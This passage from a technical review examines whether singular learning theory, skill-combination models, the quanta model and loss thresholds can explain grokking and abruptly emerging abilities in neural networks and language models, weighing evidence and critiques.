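| 9,600 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 99% |
| 15,000 | 150.0 | 96.2 | Practically 100% |

Every example favors the complex solution by the same small amount on average, but the switch is sudden because probabilities depend exponentially on the total. If both differences were ten times as large, the switch would still come at the same number of examples but would take about 100 of them instead of 1,000. First-order transitions sharpen in this way as a system grows.

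### From pentagon to hexagon

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a network small enough for them to calculate everything. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers, then tries to reconstruct the inputs. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in the network's solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. In the pentagon solution the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while in the hexagon solution it represents all six.

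The network has 18 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have c = 9. The hexagon has 8.5, because rotating the whole figure changes nothing. The pentagon has 7, because the three parameters belonging to the ignored input can also move freely. The losses are 0.04819 for the hexagon and 0.06874 for the pentagon. The hexagon should therefore take over when

0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75

The last term comes from the prior, which favors small weights, and the hexagon needs larger ones. The solution is n = 601, or about 445 without the last term. Sampling from the posterior at different values of n tests this prediction. When Chen and colleagues did so, the hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, which is consistent with the full formula. The leading terms alone would have given a rather poor prediction.

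They then trained the same network by gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, starting near a square arrangement to make transitions easier to see. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the polygon solutions and dropped abruptly between them. Each drop came with a rise in the estimated learning coefficient, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". But only a minority of the 30 runs had any transition, and none went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that the theory predicted best. According to the formula, a posterior based on 1,000 examples favors the hexagon over the pentagon by more than 1,000 to one.

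Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of transition need not correspond. For example, a high barrier between two solutions may keep gradient descent from crossing. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some number of examples. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two that would occur at very small sample sizes. Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives the order of the solutions but not how many steps training spends on each.

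### Many examples or many steps

This difference matters more for grokking than for most sudden changes. The posterior depends only on the data and the prior, which stay fixed during a grokking run, so no Bayesian transition occurs.

Defenders of the theory reply that gradient descent with noise behaves roughly like a procedure for sampling from a posterior. If so, a network should eventually spend most of its time in the region with the lowest free energy, wherever it started. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a related approach that treats the weights around each point of the training path as a small Bayesian model. Both replies make it reasonable to measure learning coefficients in trained networks. Neither gives the length of a plateau, because the free energies of two regions contain no information about how long training takes to move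 from one to the other.

*Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues looked for similar changes in larger networks. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, estimated its learning coefficient throughout training, and divided the run into stages at the points where the estimate briefly leveled off. Then they checked whether the model's behavior or internal structure had changed in each stage.

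| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts using word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to use earlier text |
| After 17,000 | None found |

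They did the same for a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned the best prediction that ignores those examples, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. It then became worse at handling unusually large inputs until step 320,000. Here too, they could identify no change in the fifth stage.

Researchers can estimate the coefficient without knowing the finished network's mechanism, which is an advantage over the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues. But a change in the coefficient may only reflect a change in the network rather than cause it. Hoogland and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave the search for a causal connection to future work. The published version of their paper also has a more cautious title, which replaces "Drives" with "and".

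The coefficient fell in some stages, including the third stage of the language model and two late stages of the regression model. In the standard example of a Bayesian transition, complexity instead rises as loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues note that a fall in c at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they call a full theoretical account an open problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports the more familiar pattern in networks that learn by trial and error. Sharp drops in their regret, the shortfall from the best possible behavior, came with sharp rises in the estimated coefficient.

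### The learning coefficient during grokking

In grokking, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data, so the loss term is nearly the same for both. If the generalizing solution has the lower coefficient c, its free energy is lower by ln n times the difference in c. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses this idea to explain which solution is preferable. It treats when training reaches that solution as a question about the dynamics of gradient descent.

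They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. After the networks had fitted their training examples, the average coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved. DeMoss and colleagues found that the compressed size of networks that grok similarly rises and then falls.

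Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss, a much older measure, and it did equally well during the jump. It peaked before the jump and fell along with the coefficient. The two diverged only after accuracy had reached its maximum, when the coefficient kept falling and the curvature rose. The experiment therefore shows that the coefficient contains information that curvature lacks, but not that this information helps explain the jump.

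The paper's formulas are harder to reconcile with its explanation. For K hidden units and numbers modulo p, the coefficient is at most pK/2 for the memorizing solution and has a general value of K(3p − 1)/2 for the solution with learned features. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, that is at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing, but the explanation needs generalizing to have the lower coefficient. The two values aren't quite comparable, because the first formula treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only the outgoing ones. Cullen and colleagues also present the second value as a reference point, which drops if some hidden units duplicate others or do nothing. But about two thirds of the units would have to be redundant before it fell below 27,136. The claim that grokking leads to a lower coefficient therefore rests on the measured curve.

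Singularity also makes little difference here under the second formula. The network has 162,816 weights, so counting weights would give half that number, 81,408. The general value is less than 1% lower.

Watanabe's theorems also use a different loss from the one in these experiments. A solution has a learning coefficient only if it is a minimum of the expected loss on new data. A memorizing network has a low training loss but a high expected loss, and nothing suggests that it is at such a minimum. Cullen and colleagues avoid this problem by studying the training loss instead. That is a sensible choice, but the theorems that connect a low coefficient with good predictions on new data then no longer apply directly.

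Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the length of the delay. The idea comes from chemistry, where the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the height of an energy barrier. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, and compared the logarithm of the delay with the change in free energy. The fitted line had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as support, but the paper's own formula would give a positive slope if the temperature is positive. The line also explained little of the variation. A repeat on 60 copies of a toy model like Chen and colleagues' was inconclusive, because the slope's sign depended on the method used to detect transitions.

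In chemistry, the delay depends on the height of the barrier between two states, so the analogy also requires measuring that barrier. Lakkapragada instead measured the difference between the states themselves, and he lists estimating the barrier as future work. He also left the 332 networks that didn't grok out of the analysis, although they could have shown whether the coefficient behaves differently when no jump follows.

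### Estimating a number that nobody can calculate

Outside a few simple models, researchers have to estimate c. The usual method is to take a random walk through the weights around a solution, with a pull back toward the starting point, and measure how much the loss rises on average. If moving in many directions leaves the loss unchanged, the average rise is small and so is the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a graphics processor to do this for one language model's training run.

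The estimate diverges if the steps are too large and doesn't settle if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the walk moves on to a better solution. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some of their solutions, though a true coefficient is always positive. They argue that the ranking of the solutions was still correct.

Lakkapragada's tests on models with known answers show how far off estimates can be. For linear networks of limited rank, theory gives c = 100r − 0.5r², where r is the rank. The fitted curve, 87.3r − 0.43r², has the right shape, but its values are about 13% too low. For polynomials, the estimates fell below half the number of coefficients, which is the correct value for a regular model. A likely reason is that high powers of x barely matter in the restricted range of inputs. At x = 0.5, x¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰, so the random walk can change that term's coefficient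 without visibly changing the loss. Lakkapragada thinks instead that the restricted range lets different polynomials agree everywhere in it, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

Such a direction counts in full in Watanabe's formula, because the formula describes what happens as n goes to infinity and even the smallest effects become visible. Real datasets are finite. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked on estimating the coefficient, warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory) that the formula's errors at finite n may be very large in networks with many weights. Chen and colleagues had 18 parameters and several hundred examples, whereas Cullen and colleagues' network had 162,816 weights, and the complete addition table modulo 53 has only 2,809 entries.

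### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse raises a more basic objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Some advocates of the theory had explained why large networks generalize by arguing that the posterior favors solutions with a low learning coefficient and that these solutions are simple. Skalse rejects the second claim because whether a low coefficient corresponds to a simple function depends on how the model maps parameters to functions, and the theory makes almost no assumptions about that mapping.

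His example is a polynomial model with 15 parameters, in which the coefficients of higher powers of x are products of more parameters. He argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the model favors x⁴ over the constant 1. The example doesn't quite show this, because each of the polynomial's five terms contributes 1/2 to c in both cases. But a smaller model does show the effect he describes. Let f(x) = a³ + bx. The constant 1 requires a = 1 and b = 0, where both parameters contribute 1/2, so c = 1. The line f(x) = x requires a = 0 and b = 1. There the loss grows with the sixth power of a, so a contributes only 1/6 while b still contributes 1/2. This gives c = 2/3, which makes the line simpler than the constant by this measure.

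Daniel Murfet, a co-author of both Chen and colleagues' and Hoogland and colleagues' papers, accepted most of this in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. He concedes that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize on real data, but he thinks it reduces that question to the more precise one of why networks on such data have low learning coefficients. Skalse agreed with Liam Carroll, who had written one of the posts Skalse was criticizing, that in practice a low coefficient tends to go with simplicity. Lakkapragada mentions one unpublished exception, in which a large memorizing network had a lower coefficient than a simple model that generalized.

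Skalse's other main complaint is that classical theory already explains generalization with unlimited data, the case that Watanabe's theorems describe. He accepts treating gradient descent as Bayesian sampling because he considers the two similar in practice. Another participant, who had worked on modular addition, thought this assumption was the weak point. If training simply sampled from the posterior, it would be hard to explain why networks that can generalize on modular addition sometimes memorize first.

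None of this settles whether singular learning theory can explain sudden changes. Skalse himself wrote that he would not be surprised if the theory explained grokking or double descent well, and Murfet thinks it is mainly valuable for explaining transitions and emerging structure rather than generalization.

### Bayesian statistics or a new framework?

AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, introduces the subject as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep networks. That description is accurate for the mathematics, since Watanabe kept the prior, the posterior and the free energy, and replaced d/2 with a number that equals d/2 whenever the model is regular. The title of his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, places the work in the field that critics say it should replace. The boundary between singular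 learning theory and rival explanations is also unclear. Skalse prefers to explain generalization by the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, but Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that this too is learning theory for singular models.

If Watanabe's work counts as existing theory, then existing theory allowed for sudden changes as the number of training examples grows more than a decade before grokking was named. The newer claim, that networks trained by gradient descent move between the same solutions for related reasons, is still a conjecture and includes no formula for the delay.

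## Can any of these theories account for abilities that appear as language models grow?

A language model's average loss on new text falls smoothly as its developers scale it up. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla family of models:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

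where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula has no threshold, yet some abilities appear abruptly, in a few cases even under a continuous score. A theory has to explain how both can be true, and ideally it would also predict which abilities appear at which scale.

Generalization bounds are less useful here than in grokking. Large language models often see each piece of training text only once or a few times, so their loss on new text is almost the same as their training loss, as Arora and Goyal note. The generalization gap is therefore small both in the smaller model that lacks an ability and in the larger model that has it, so a bound on the gap can't distinguish the two models.

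### From falling loss to skills

The constant 1.61 represents the inherent uncertainty of language. People could continue most sentences in several ways, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every word. The other two terms make up the model's excess loss, which Arora and Goyal connect to its misunderstandings. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.05, of which 0.44 is excess. With ten times as many of both, the total loss falls by only 11%, to 1.83, but the excess halves to 0.22.

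In their example of a misunderstanding, taken from Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns both readings equal probability has an excess loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the question of who feared violence.

Arora and Goyal take the scaling formula as given and don't analyze training. They assume that understanding a piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a very large set. They also assume that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that a model's average loss on the questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.

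Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of the pieces. It doesn't follow that the model fails 10% of the time on each skill, since the mistakes may cluster in pieces that need particular skills. Arora and Goyal's theorem limits this clustering. Let θ be the share of pieces with a mistake. Then at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

H(θ) < kθ·[q ln(q/α) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − α))], where q = αβ

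and H is the binary entropy from the perceptron example.

The proof counts the possible sets of mistakes, of which there are about exp(T·H(θ)) for T pieces of text. For any one of these sets and any group containing a share α of the skills, on average a share α of the skills needed in the set belong to the group. The probability that this share reaches q is about exp(−T·R), where R is the right-hand side of the condition. If R is larger than H(θ), the probability is tiny even when summed over all possible sets, as in a description-length bound, so mistakes can't cluster that much.

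For combinations of skills, Arora and Goyal join the pieces of text in pairs. A model that makes mistakes on a share θ of the pieces makes mistakes on at most 2θ of the pairs. Halving θ therefore gives pairs of skills the guarantee that single skills had before. With k = 8, the condition gives these limits on the error rate for at least 80% of the skills, pairs or groups:

| Share of text with a mistake | Single skills | Pairs of skills | Groups of four |
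| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 56% | 98% | No limit |
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

Each row corresponds to roughly ten times as many parameters and training tokens as the row above. Models therefore reach a given level of competence on pairs of skills one row later than on single skills, and on groups of four two rows later.

This may be why several abilities seem to emerge together, but all the limits in the table fall gradually, and Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" the better term for most tasks.

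The more striking result is that a model can become good at combinations of skills it has never seen. Suppose there are 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of them. After a thousandfold increase in data, with parameters to match, the guarantee extends to most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² ordered groups of eight, far more than 10 trillion tokens of text could contain. Arora and Goyal call this "slingshot generalization" because it seems to exceed what the usual theory of generalization allows. However, they assume most of this generalization from the start. Their scaling formula describes the loss on new text, which contains many new combinations of skills. If that loss falls, the model must already be handling many of those combinations.

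The theory predicts much less about which abilities appear. It implies that models learn frequent skills before rare ones, and that they learn skills more effectively from more complex text, with a larger k, for the same loss. It can't predict when a model will become good at mathematics or programming, because the formula gives only the loss over all text. Up to 20% of the skills in the table may also be exceptions, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

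A different random-graph argument does produce a threshold. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), skills are points, and a model can combine two of them if a chain of links connects them. If the average skill has less than one link, all connected groups are small. Above one link, a single giant group appears, containing a share g of the skills, where

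g = 1 − e^(−cg)

and c is the average number of links. This share is zero up to c = 1, then 18% at 1.1 and 58% at 1.5. A task that needs eight random skills from the giant group is still nearly impossible at c = 1.5, with a chance of about 1%, but has a chance of 61% at c = 3.

With infinitely many skills, this is a true phase transition. If a task mixes skills of different levels, its accuracy is an average of several such curves and rises more smoothly. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) links any two learned skills that occur in the same text, then also looks for a giant group. But predicting when three-digit addition will appear requires knowing which skills it needs and how they connect, and nobody knows this for a real language model.

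### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that abrupt changes happen all the time but that most of them are too small to show in the average loss. On their account, a network acquires discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the ones it can use most often. The quantum in place k on this list helps with a share of all predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network with the first n quanta has an excess loss of about

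n^(−α)

times a constant. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls like N^(−α). That is the kind of smooth curve that scaling laws describe.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which this happens. It contains 500 versions of sparse parity, each depending on a different three of 100 bits, and a marker in each input identifies the version. They set α to 0.4, so the most common version makes up about 35% of the examples, while the 100th makes up about one in 1,800. The loss on each version stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a time or network size that differed between versions. The average loss over all versions followed a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes.

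When a network goes from guessing to answering perfectly on the 100th version, the average loss falls by only about 0.05% of its starting value. A researcher watching only the average would miss the jump, but it would be obvious on a benchmark for that version.

Unlike most of the theories so far, this one predicts the order in which abilities appear. A model should first learn what is most often useful for predicting its training text, and Michaud and colleagues suggest using this frequency to forecast future abilities. But the theory assumes the jumps rather than explaining them. In the toy dataset, they occur because the relevant bits in a parity problem are hard to find, and computational learning theory explains why. It's much less clear that most of what a language model learns is hard to find in the same way.

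Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in Pythia, a family of open language models, by comparing models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one size. On most, it fell at several sizes, which they attribute to several quanta helping with the same token. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it can explain a sharp drop by one quantum and a gradual decline by several. They acknowledge that treating learning as smooth might be simpler. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

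Their other test concerns the frequencies. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which weights mattered for each prediction. If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law, with an exponent of about −1.08 to match Pythia's scaling curve. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the theory, but the uncertainty is too large for a strong test. At one end of the ±0.2 range, halving the excess loss would take about five times as many parameters, and at the other end, more than 30 million times as many.

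### Later tests of separate skills

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quanta model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The quanta model assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. If the exponent for parameters is α = 0.4, doubling the number of training steps should then reduce the excess loss by 18%. The paper proposes a Domino model instead, in which the exponents for parameters and training steps are equal, so the same doubling reduces the excess loss by 24%. One would expect equal exponents if a network learned skills one after another at a steady pace. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

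*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes two recent tests on language models. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) divided a model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. This is good evidence for the link between smooth loss and separate jumps, because it comes from language models rather than a dataset designed to produce the effect. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models saved at different points in training and found that the models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If skills depend on one another like this, frequency alone can't determine the order in which a model learns them. Michaud and colleagues had noted that their model leaves out such dependencies.

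*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the idea that quanta are indivisible. In its experiments, transformers saw each example only once and performed poorly on both training and test data until they suddenly mastered the task. Before then, useful internal features had been forming gradually while the loss hardly changed. If each feature counts as a quantum, then a quantum may not reduce the loss until the model has learned others, which contradicts the assumption that produces the smooth curve.

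*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model to motivate a formula for the loss when both the number of parameters and the amount of unique text are limited. The quanta argument addresses each limit separately and doesn't determine how to combine them, so a good fit would support the combined formula but wouldn't show that skills are discrete.

### Thresholds in the loss

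Average loss sometimes predicts abilities well, which is surprising if it hides their arrival. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues, compares models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Another 28 were smaller and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Models with equal loss did equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size.

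On eight of these sets, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Those four were the exams MMLU and C-Eval, and the GSM8K math word problems in English and in Chinese translation. Because these are two kinds of task, each in two languages, the shared threshold is less surprising than it would be across four unrelated tests.

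This explains why an ability can seem to require a certain size. If all models train on the same amount of text, larger ones have a lower loss, and only those above some size get below 2.2. But it describes the threshold in terms of loss instead of size without explaining why there is one. The flat part of the MMLU scores doesn't seem to come from the multiple-choice format, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the harder tasks are the ones with thresholds. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another proposal, by Huang and colleagues, in which mechanisms for memorizing and generalizing compete inside the network, as in accounts of grokking.

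The number 2.2 also has no meaning outside these experiments, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict such a threshold from models that had not yet reached it. They used versions of the open language model OpenLLaMA saved at different points in training. The 3-billion-parameter versions all scored near chance on four tasks when given only a few worked examples in the prompt.

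Fine-tuning these versions, which means giving them extra training on the task itself, moved the threshold to a higher pretraining loss, and more examples moved it further. With D examples, the threshold followed the formula

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability actually appeared on all four tasks, judging by OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

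Snell and colleagues tested how far ahead this works by removing the stronger versions from the fit. On MMLU, forecasts still succeeded for models trained with 4.3 times as much computation. The multiple was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical acceptability) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA (a set of common-sense questions). Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted performance across a thousandfold increase in computation, though only for abilities already above chance.

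An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in model size. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, they predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, or somewhere between 250 and 500 billion. By that conversion, a loss difference of 0.1 corresponds to a two- to threefold difference in size. Nobody could check the APPS forecast, because Llama 2 has no larger version.

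These forecasts count against the view that thresholds are inherently unpredictable, but no theory predicted the formula behind them. The quanta model fits loosely, since fine-tuning makes the relevant skill more frequent in the training data, so the language model should learn it sooner. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out an ability that was already there. In the first case, a theory would have to explain how a skill forms, as theories of grokking try to do. In the second, the ability would exist before it shows up on the benchmark.

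### What average loss leaves open

Description-length bounds now exist for language models too, and Wilson cites them as evidence that the established theory covers such models. But these bounds limit the average loss over all text, so they constrain any single ability only loosely. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a bound guarantees that the average loss per token on new text is at most 0.05 above the training loss. If the gap were zero on all other tokens, the loss on those answers could be 500 higher than in training and still be within the bound. Guessing among 100 equally likely answers gives a loss of only 4.6, so a model that can't do arithmetic at all could satisfy the bound.

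One could prove a bound for arithmetic alone by treating the arithmetic examples in the training text as a separate sample. The bound would still compare a model's results on those examples with its results on new problems, and it wouldn't predict how large a model must be to solve either.

In a position paper, *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that even a perfect average loss can leave a model's abilities undetermined. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that different models fit the same distribution of text equally well, so no amount of data from it can distinguish them.

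Reizinger and colleagues first consider a small artificial language with two rules. Every sentence has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come before the b's. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training text, and the loss doesn't depend on how a model completes it. Trained transformers nevertheless completed 43.7% of such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's. The researchers then added a training signal that either encouraged or discouraged this behavior. The models reached the same test loss but differed widely in how often they produced equal numbers.

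The second case is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier work by Xie and colleagues had proved that a model that exactly matches a certain kind of training text will have this ability. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second model that is identical except on prompts made of n examples and a question. There it makes the second most likely answer slightly more likely than the right one. Long prompts of this form are very rare in the assumed text, and the difference in loss shrinks at least as fast as

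c^n ln 2

for some c below 1. With c = 0.5 and 20 examples, the two models' losses differ by less than one millionth, yet one of them gets every such prompt wrong.

In the third case, two networks compute the same function with different weights. No test of their outputs can distinguish them before fine-tuning, but they may learn at different speeds during it. As evidence, Reizinger and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues (2023), in which models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

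None of this contradicts a theorem of statistical learning theory, since generalization bounds cover only the average loss on data from the same source as the training data. The first case concerns prompts that this source never produces, the second concerns prompts that it almost never produces, and the third concerns what happens after further training on other data. A guarantee about average loss is therefore not enough to determine which abilities a model has. Reizinger and colleagues suggest building on the existing mathematical tools by extending PAC-Bayes bounds to generative models and dependent data, and by proving bounds on quantities other than average loss, such as accuracy at in-context learning.

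The argument also shows only that such models can exist. Training might never produce the second model in the in-context case, and real text may contain enough lists of worked examples that a model that can't follow them would have a noticeably higher loss. Du and colleagues found in their experiments that models with the same loss had the same abilities. But those models shared their training text and architecture, and probably also any bias in training toward some equally good solutions over others. Reizinger and colleagues would expect that bias to matter. Du and colleagues also describe large language models as generally under-trained, which means their loss is far from the near-perfect loss that Reizinger and colleagues want theorists to study.

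Snell and colleagues give a more realistic example using OpenLLaMA, which exists in two series that differ only in their training text. When both were measured on the same separate collection of web text, the second series began to succeed on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first. Two models can therefore predict that text equally well while only one of them does better than chance on one of these tests. A theory of which abilities appear will need to account for the content of the training data as well as how well the model predicts text overall.

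### The complex-systems view

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss the fundamental issue. He argues that neural networks are complex systems like those in physics, chemistry and biology, and that their abilities come from many simple parts working together. A person can describe each artificial neuron exactly and still be unable to derive what the whole network will do.

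He argues in part that small changes can have large effects. He cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a network as much as replacing all its starting weights with new random values. He compares this to the weather, which follows deterministic laws but is very sensitive to its initial state. He concludes that it's practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire a given ability.

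A network's abilities may be predictable even if its individual weights are too sensitive to predict. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day a year ahead, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January in most of Europe. The five modular-addition runs of Nanda and colleagues and the loss curves of Du and colleagues suggest that two networks can end up with completely different weights and the same abilities. The forecasts by Snell and colleagues are modest, but they succeeded in cases where Havlík's conclusion seems to rule out forecasting.

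If extreme sensitivity extended to abilities, the scale at which an ability appears should vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Zhao and colleagues found such variation on some tasks, but van der Wal and colleagues found mostly consistent timing in language models. Havlík's account doesn't predict which tasks will show this variation, or the model size or loss at which a given ability will appear.

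## What evidence would count for or against each view?

In most work on grokking, researchers trained a network, watched its test accuracy jump, and then looked for a quantity that had changed along the way. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, because researchers fit the theory to an observation they already have. A theory predicts an observation when researchers built the theory without using that observation.

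Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference between prediction and accommodation in terms of overfitting, which learning theorists also study in models. Data contain noise, and someone who adjusts a theory until it fits all the data may have fitted the noise too. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only if it doesn't guard against this.

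Their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) retells it, has two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If we can inspect both theories, we can compare them directly with a score such as Akaike's,

log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − k

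where k is the number of adjustable constants. Suppose Annie's formula for the grokking delay has eight constants and a log probability of −40, and Penny's has two constants and −44. Penny's score is better, −46 against −48, and it makes no difference who predicted what. But if we don't know how the two of them arrived at their theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

A published plot of grokking doesn't usually show how many norms, layers and proxies the researcher tried first. Suppose that 40 irrelevant measures are each as likely to rise as to fall during the plateau. If the runs were independent, one or two of the 40 would fall in all five runs by chance. Runs with the same settings resemble one another, so the real number could be closer to 20.

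Fitting can still be a useful first step. The encyclopedia gives John Worrall's example of the wave theory of light. Physicists use the bright and dark fringes from a sodium lamp to calculate the light's wavelength. The fringes don't support the wave theory itself, since the wavelength was chosen to match them. But once the wavelength is fixed, the theory predicts the results of other experiments, and those results can support it.

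*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* relates the delay to the logarithm of how much the weight norm shrinks between memorization and generalization. Because the final norm is unknown until the network has generalized, the law can be fitted to a finished run, but predicting a new run's delay would require taking that norm from earlier runs. An informative contrast comes from 15 runs on sparse parity, in which the norm grew instead of shrinking and there was no delay.

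*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) comes closer to real prediction because it forecasts the time of the jump while the network is still on the plateau. It uses spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate. Across ten seeds, the final forecasts were all within 20% of the true time, and the first accurate forecast in each run came an average of 12,370 steps before the jump. However, the critical entropy was 0.609 for arithmetic modulo 97 and 0.655 for permutations, so researchers have to measure it again for each kind of task. A forecasting method also needs testing on runs that never grok, to see how often it gives a false alarm.

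### Ranking measures across thousands of networks

Researchers have tested theories of ordinary generalization on a much larger scale. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image-recognition networks and calculated about 40 generalization measures for each. A generalization measure is a number computed without test data that is supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. The main experiment used three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and weight decay, for a total of 2,187 combinations. The researchers stopped training each network at the same low training loss, because otherwise differences in loss could have predicted part of the gap.

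They then compared the networks in pairs. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the share of pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks wrongly. One version of sharpness, which measures how easily small changes in the weights raise the training loss, had a τ of 0.48, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. A bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms had a τ of −0.54, so it ranked only about 23% correctly, which is worse than chance. This bound is closely related to the products of norms that Oneto and colleagues plotted during grokking.

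A high τ can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that ranks networks only by depth and breaks ties at random. It would have a τ of 0.36 on their networks, because depth strongly affects the gap. So they also varied one setting at a time, calculated τ for each, and averaged the seven results. On this average, the depth-only measure scores 0.11 and the sharpness measure scores 0.52.

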